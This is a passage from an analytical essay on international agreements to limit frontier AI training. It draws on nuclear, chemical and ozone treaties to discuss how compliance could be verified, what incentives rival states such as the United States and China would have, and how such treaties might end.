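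Their objection is strongest against a ban on military AI, where inspectors would have to tell one use of software from another. Under a compute threshold, they would have the narrower task of establishing how many operations went into a training run, whoever ordered it. This is a good reason to follow Daley, who ranks data centres as harder to verify than missile silos but easier than fermenters. Monitors have a good chance of finding a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, because it is a large physical installation that needs a lot of power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain.

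It is harder to find out what a data centre is doing than to locate it. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work. In 1967 an American official described a similar problem with nuclear plants, which outsiders could often locate but usually couldn't see inside without an inspection. States accepted those inspections partly because a nuclear plant held few other secrets. Because a data centre holds many, a cap on training is much more feasible if monitors can count operations without seeing the rest.

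### Adapting nuclear verification

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that limits on AI could be verified. The study covers treaties on non-proliferation, American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear testing. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure.

The IAEA's original, weaker safeguards concentrated on sites declared by governments and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to a bomb, states strengthened the system with an Additional Protocol, which allows inspectors to visit many more places, including suspected secret ones. By one count that Baker cites, seven non-nuclear states have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, and none acquired them as a member. North Korea, which did acquire them, announced its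 withdrawal first.

Baker then considers the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, with verification mechanisms built into the chips. Each of the main obstacles has a nuclear counterpart that states overcame. Companies may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already accept for non-proliferation.

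The optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited verification system early, with powers they could expand later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Washington and Moscow, for instance, inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

The nuclear record is less reassuring than "no known major failure" suggests, because undiscovered violations would not appear in it and the Additional Protocol had faced only one known case of a state pursuing a weapon, again Iran. Coe and Vaynman argue that states adopt intrusive monitoring mainly where inspections expose few secrets, so the systems Baker studied may be unusually favourable cases. Baker concedes that governments are probably less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for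 nuclear weapons.

Scher argues in a 2026 paper that even if monitors could see every large training run, researchers could keep improving algorithms in small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow twice that much outside monitored facilities, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, which makes the later stages of their work easier to detect.

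To cover this research, Scher lists 28 possible measures, many of which rely on people rather than chips. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated code reviews that report only violations. Human sources have sometimes worked in the past. An opposition group exposed Iran's programme, and defectors exposed Biopreparat, though it had been running for 16 years when the first defector left. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to report it.

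Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful about the nuclear comparison. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has an equally accepted way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz are writing about military AI, and their objection applies more to a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities than to one that limits computation.

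### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Technical progress won't necessarily settle these disputes, and Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. Daley's first example is the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

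Each government based its number on how much doubt and how much spying it would tolerate, not on the science. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive verification.

For AI, Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which each side declares its large training runs and lets the other monitor them. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides. This leaves doubt about its compliance, which opponents in the other country use to demand a stricter standard of verification. Meeting it requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

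Better analytical tools help monitors detect a forbidden training run, but they also reveal more secrets from the same data. Even summary reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore judge each disclosure by the most that anyone might eventually learn from it.

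Opponents can exploit real technical problems too. In the test-ban debates they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments about the size of hidden training run that monitors must be able to catch, and how quickly they must catch it. Domestic politics can also favour agreement. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, says the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

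The Cold War cases only partly support Daley's argument. Satellites helped make SALT possible, and the INF sensor made inspections more acceptable. In both cases, new technology revealed more about compliance without exposing secrets to the same degree. Daley describes how the opposite could happen with AI but does not measure how likely that is. The proposed safeguard, which Daley calls "filterability", is a system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what monitors collected and kept. Researchers have tested a way to reduce leaks of other information on six narrow tasks, but whether it would withstand a hostile state is still conjecture.

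Daley also recommends joint technical work before governments commit to positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system now has a working network of sensors around the world, but the treaty had still not entered into force when Baker described it in 2023, so the ban was not yet binding. AI developers are also moving too fast for a twenty-year programme. Daley suggests short, repeated trials, which national or unofficial groups could begin.

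### A threshold that ages

Even perfect monitoring of a compute threshold would become less useful over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. New START did not have this problem, since its limit on deployed warheads covered the same thing when the treaty expired as when it began.

Suppose that training efficiency triples every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years, a training run at a fixed compute threshold would achieve what had originally taken nine times as many operations, without anyone breaking the treaty. If efficiency only doubled each year, the factor would be four.

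The rate under a treaty could be lower than threefold. Scher's 2026 paper reports that several of the most important algorithmic improvements bring different benefits at small and large scales, so a rate measured on the largest models may not apply to runs below a cap. Scher also guesses that a credible ban on frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question. A limit on training wouldn't cover that computation, which would weaken the threshold further.

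Baker proposes updating the threshold so that it keeps covering dangerous models. The Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that this may be difficult. Its members revise their export control lists by consensus, and Russia has obstructed updates since it invaded Ukraine. The two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft would face the same risk of deadlock.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan analyses a different kind of ageing, which comes from the growing supply of computing power. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, leaving the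 leader much less time to respond.

As that time shrinks, the two countries need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating once 18.9 months have passed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs come from a hypothetical scenario, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the military secrets it might expose. Including them would make cooperation harder to sustain.

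A treaty could slow Gan's clock by limiting the production of new chips. It would have less control over the efficiency gains that erode a threshold, because much of the research behind them needs few chips.

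## Whether rival states would sign, comply and stay

Monitoring can show whether a state is complying with a treaty, but governments sign one only when they expect to gain from it. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from bans on the crossbow to recent treaties, and concluded that success depends on how desirable restraint is to the states concerned and how feasible it is.

The desirability of arms control depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, which here includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and danger to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply in practice, whether rivals can verify that they do, and how many states have to agree.

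### Weapons that states give up and weapons they keep

Nuclear weapons can cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, while nine keep nuclear arsenals. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to nuclear weapons being more valuable, because they give their owners political power that chemical weapons don't. Arms control works most often on weapons that are not especially valuable.

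States sometimes limit valuable weapons. Washington and Moscow capped their nuclear forces for decades, under rules much more complicated than a ban. Lamberth and Scharre point out that those treaties needed only two parties and restricted production in peacetime, not use in war. A weapon's high value seems to be a greater obstacle to abolishing it than to limiting its numbers.

The test is easier to apply with hindsight. Before 1914 no government knew how useful poison gas would be. The existing ban covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany stayed technically within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Governments today are similarly guessing at what frontier AI is worth to them.

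Lamberth and Scharre write about military AI. Their test gives a mixed result for a cap on frontier training, and desirability is the harder half to meet. Governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth as well as military power, and no AI disaster has affected opinion as Hiroshima did. The best argument for restraint is probably the risk of instability. The superpowers limited missile defences, which are not horrible in themselves, because they feared an arms race and a temptation to strike first. A race to superintelligence could raise the same fears.

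Feasibility looks better, because a limit on operations is a clear rule, a developer is unlikely to break it by accident, and a few states control most of the necessary chips. Lamberth and Scharre think chip controls could work even if some chips got through, because a violator has to assemble a large number of them. States have also found it easier to ban weapons their forces did not yet rely on, such as blinding lasers, and no state's forces yet rely on superintelligence. But a cap as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations would also stop companies from training successors to models that they and their governments already use.

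States comply with agreements more because they fear retaliation than because the agreements are legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A state that broke a compute cap would likewise expect its rival to resume training. That threat deters cheating only if the rival would still have time to catch up, and supporters of a treaty fear superintelligence partly because the rival might not.

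### The Baruch Plan and the NPT

The United States made the first serious proposal for international control of nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how it failed. In March 1946, advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own all fissionable raw material and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none of them would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

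Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made the terms harsher. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start. Violators would face swift punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what Moscow had and then halt the plan with little loss. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. Moscow's two bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and the plan required it to reveal both immediately. The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided, since it would have made the United States destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. In December, ten members of the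 UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as parity between the two powers in both conventional and nuclear forces. They also warn that because this is a single case, the course of the negotiations is better evidence than the outcome.

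By the time the superpowers negotiated the NPT, each could destroy the other and both feared that more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Negotiations began in earnest in 1965. States without nuclear weapons eventually renounced them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The bargain required little of the superpowers, since neither had to scrap any warheads.

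In a 2025 RAND study, which Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues compared the Baruch Plan with the NPT. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained by stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see a benefit in collective restraint.

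A state that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. An AI race may never reach a comparable point, because Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which better AI stops adding to a state's power. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an attack, so a limit on AI would be less frightening to accept but also less urgent.

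Fearon also thinks such AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. Washington and Beijing would then share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from others, which is the closest thing in AI to the basis of the NPT. That shared interest supports an agreement on who may have such models more than a cap on the two leading countries. Nuclear history provides little evidence about whether China would accept a cap. The Quincy Institute notes that China usually stayed out of agreements that limited arsenals and kept a smaller force of its own, so SALT and START mostly show how Moscow behaved.

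### The incentives in the Montreal Protocol

States had trade and financial reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Its parties stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and export markets. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund helped pay their compliance costs. If consensus failed, a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, and the new limits bound every party without another ratification. Companies also expected to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, announced in 1988 that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons.

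Work on AI has drawn less on these incentives than on the ozone treaties' move from a general convention to binding limits. Finke would reverse that order for AI, imposing restrictions at the start and settling the conditions for lifting them later, because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear while AI development is fast and exponential.

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions have the clearest counterpart in AI, in restrictions on chips. Hatz describes a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and together restrict essential inputs to states that stayed out. O'Keefe modelled it on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, but its incentives are similar to the ozone treaty's. They would work best on countries that import chips and have no realistic way to make them. They would work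 less well on China, which already faces American export controls and is trying to replace the chips it can't buy. The inducement for China might have to be an end to those controls.

The ozone fund's payments are harder to copy because they helped countries buy harmless equipment, whereas sharing advanced AI could spread the capabilities that the treaty was meant to contain. A rule for tightening limits without a new treaty would suit a compute threshold, since a fixed threshold restricts capabilities less as algorithms improve. But governments that accepted majority votes on refrigerants may not accept them on a technology they consider vital to their security, and the draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the veto.

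The lack of a substitute is the most serious difference. A refrigerator with a new coolant does the same job, and no country becomes weaker by switching. Smaller or specialised models could replace a frontier model for some purposes, but not all. The nearest equivalent would be a provably safe AI system that still delivered much of the economic benefit. Finke considers this as one of the conditions for lifting a cap, but notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach. A treaty would therefore have to hold while researchers looked for a substitute that might not exist.

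### Would China sign in good faith?

Two papers published six weeks apart in 2026 start from the same fact, that China is behind in AI, and reach opposite conclusions. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China needs an agreement now. He compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson expected China to lack anything similar for at least six months, and thinks Beijing could reasonably fear an American cyberattack.

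The Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China can't safely wait that long and might instead try to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC's chip factories. Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos.

The obvious objection comes from Ferguson's own precedent. In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, and it built a bomb instead of accepting limits. The best reply is that Stalin could escape that weakness by building a bomb, and Xi Jinping may have no equivalent option. Soviet scientists needed only a few years to end the American monopoly, and even a small arsenal changed their country's position. China can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips, and American models will keep improving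 while it tries to build its own machines.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also expect China to favour a treaty, but as a way to slow the United States while China cheats. Their best argument is that American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Biopreparat, which secretly developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, would have been a stronger example.

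Versailles is a weaker precedent because the victors imposed it on a defeated country and, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. Rivals under an AI treaty could respond more easily, by resuming training.

Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, software, cloud access and talent. They argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, citing an alleged fraud over the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations that sought the same chips through cloud services. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these examples. The same leaks also weaken the export controls their proposal depends on. Inspectors inside Chinese data centres might well see more than export officials can from outside.

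The terms China accepted would be better evidence in this dispute than its signature, which is compatible with both papers. A government that planned to cheat would want quick limits on American companies and light inspections of Chinese ones. A government that feared an American attack would have more reason to accept burdensome checks, such as registering its chips and admitting monitors, before it received much in return. Refusing those checks would be ambiguous, because inspections can also show an enemy where to strike, as Soviet leaders feared in 1946.

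China could also show good faith by restraining its own laboratories before a treaty required it, for instance by stopping them from releasing their most capable open-weight models. Its conduct under arms control treaties it has joined, such as the CWC, would be more relevant than its trade record, but neither paper covers it.

The United States may be the more reluctant party. Ferguson quotes a White House document from March 2026 that describes "global AI dominance" as the national strategy. Ferguson also cites Anthropic's call for policies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. American confidence in a lasting lead was also an obstacle to agreement in 1946.

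### How treaties end

A treaty that both powers signed would still have to last. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that spring the NPT's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. McNamara observed in 2024 that several nuclear treaties had collapsed just as people were again looking to them as models for AI.

Of the two events of 2026, the lapse of New START is more serious, because its limits are no longer binding, whereas the NPT remains in force despite the failed review. A similar lapse would probably matter sooner under a compute cap. A country needs years to build a large number of missiles, but companies with chips already in place could resume training within weeks.

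Finke examined how comparable treaties end. None specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly set out how long they last and how a dissatisfied member may leave.

| Treaty | Intended duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years, then until a member gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
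| Treaty limiting missile defences | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| NPT | 25 years at first, unlimited since 1995 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew in 2003 |
| BWC | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| New START | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
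| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn |

The BWC shows that long membership does not prove compliance. A state that intends to cheat may prefer to stay in the treaty, since leaving would alert everyone else.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties failed to agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. They could also leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke concedes that developers who expected the cap to end could spend the final months preparing to expand.

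The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free to train again before it opened. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free in time. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had longer notice periods.

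This reasoning assumes that a training run at the limit would need a large new data centre. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand H100 chips working at half speed would reach it in about 23 days, and an existing data centre could house them. By Finke's logic, the notice period would then have to shrink to a few weeks, which would give the remaining members little warning. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Whether members could safely commit to staying would therefore depend partly on how many capable states remained outside.
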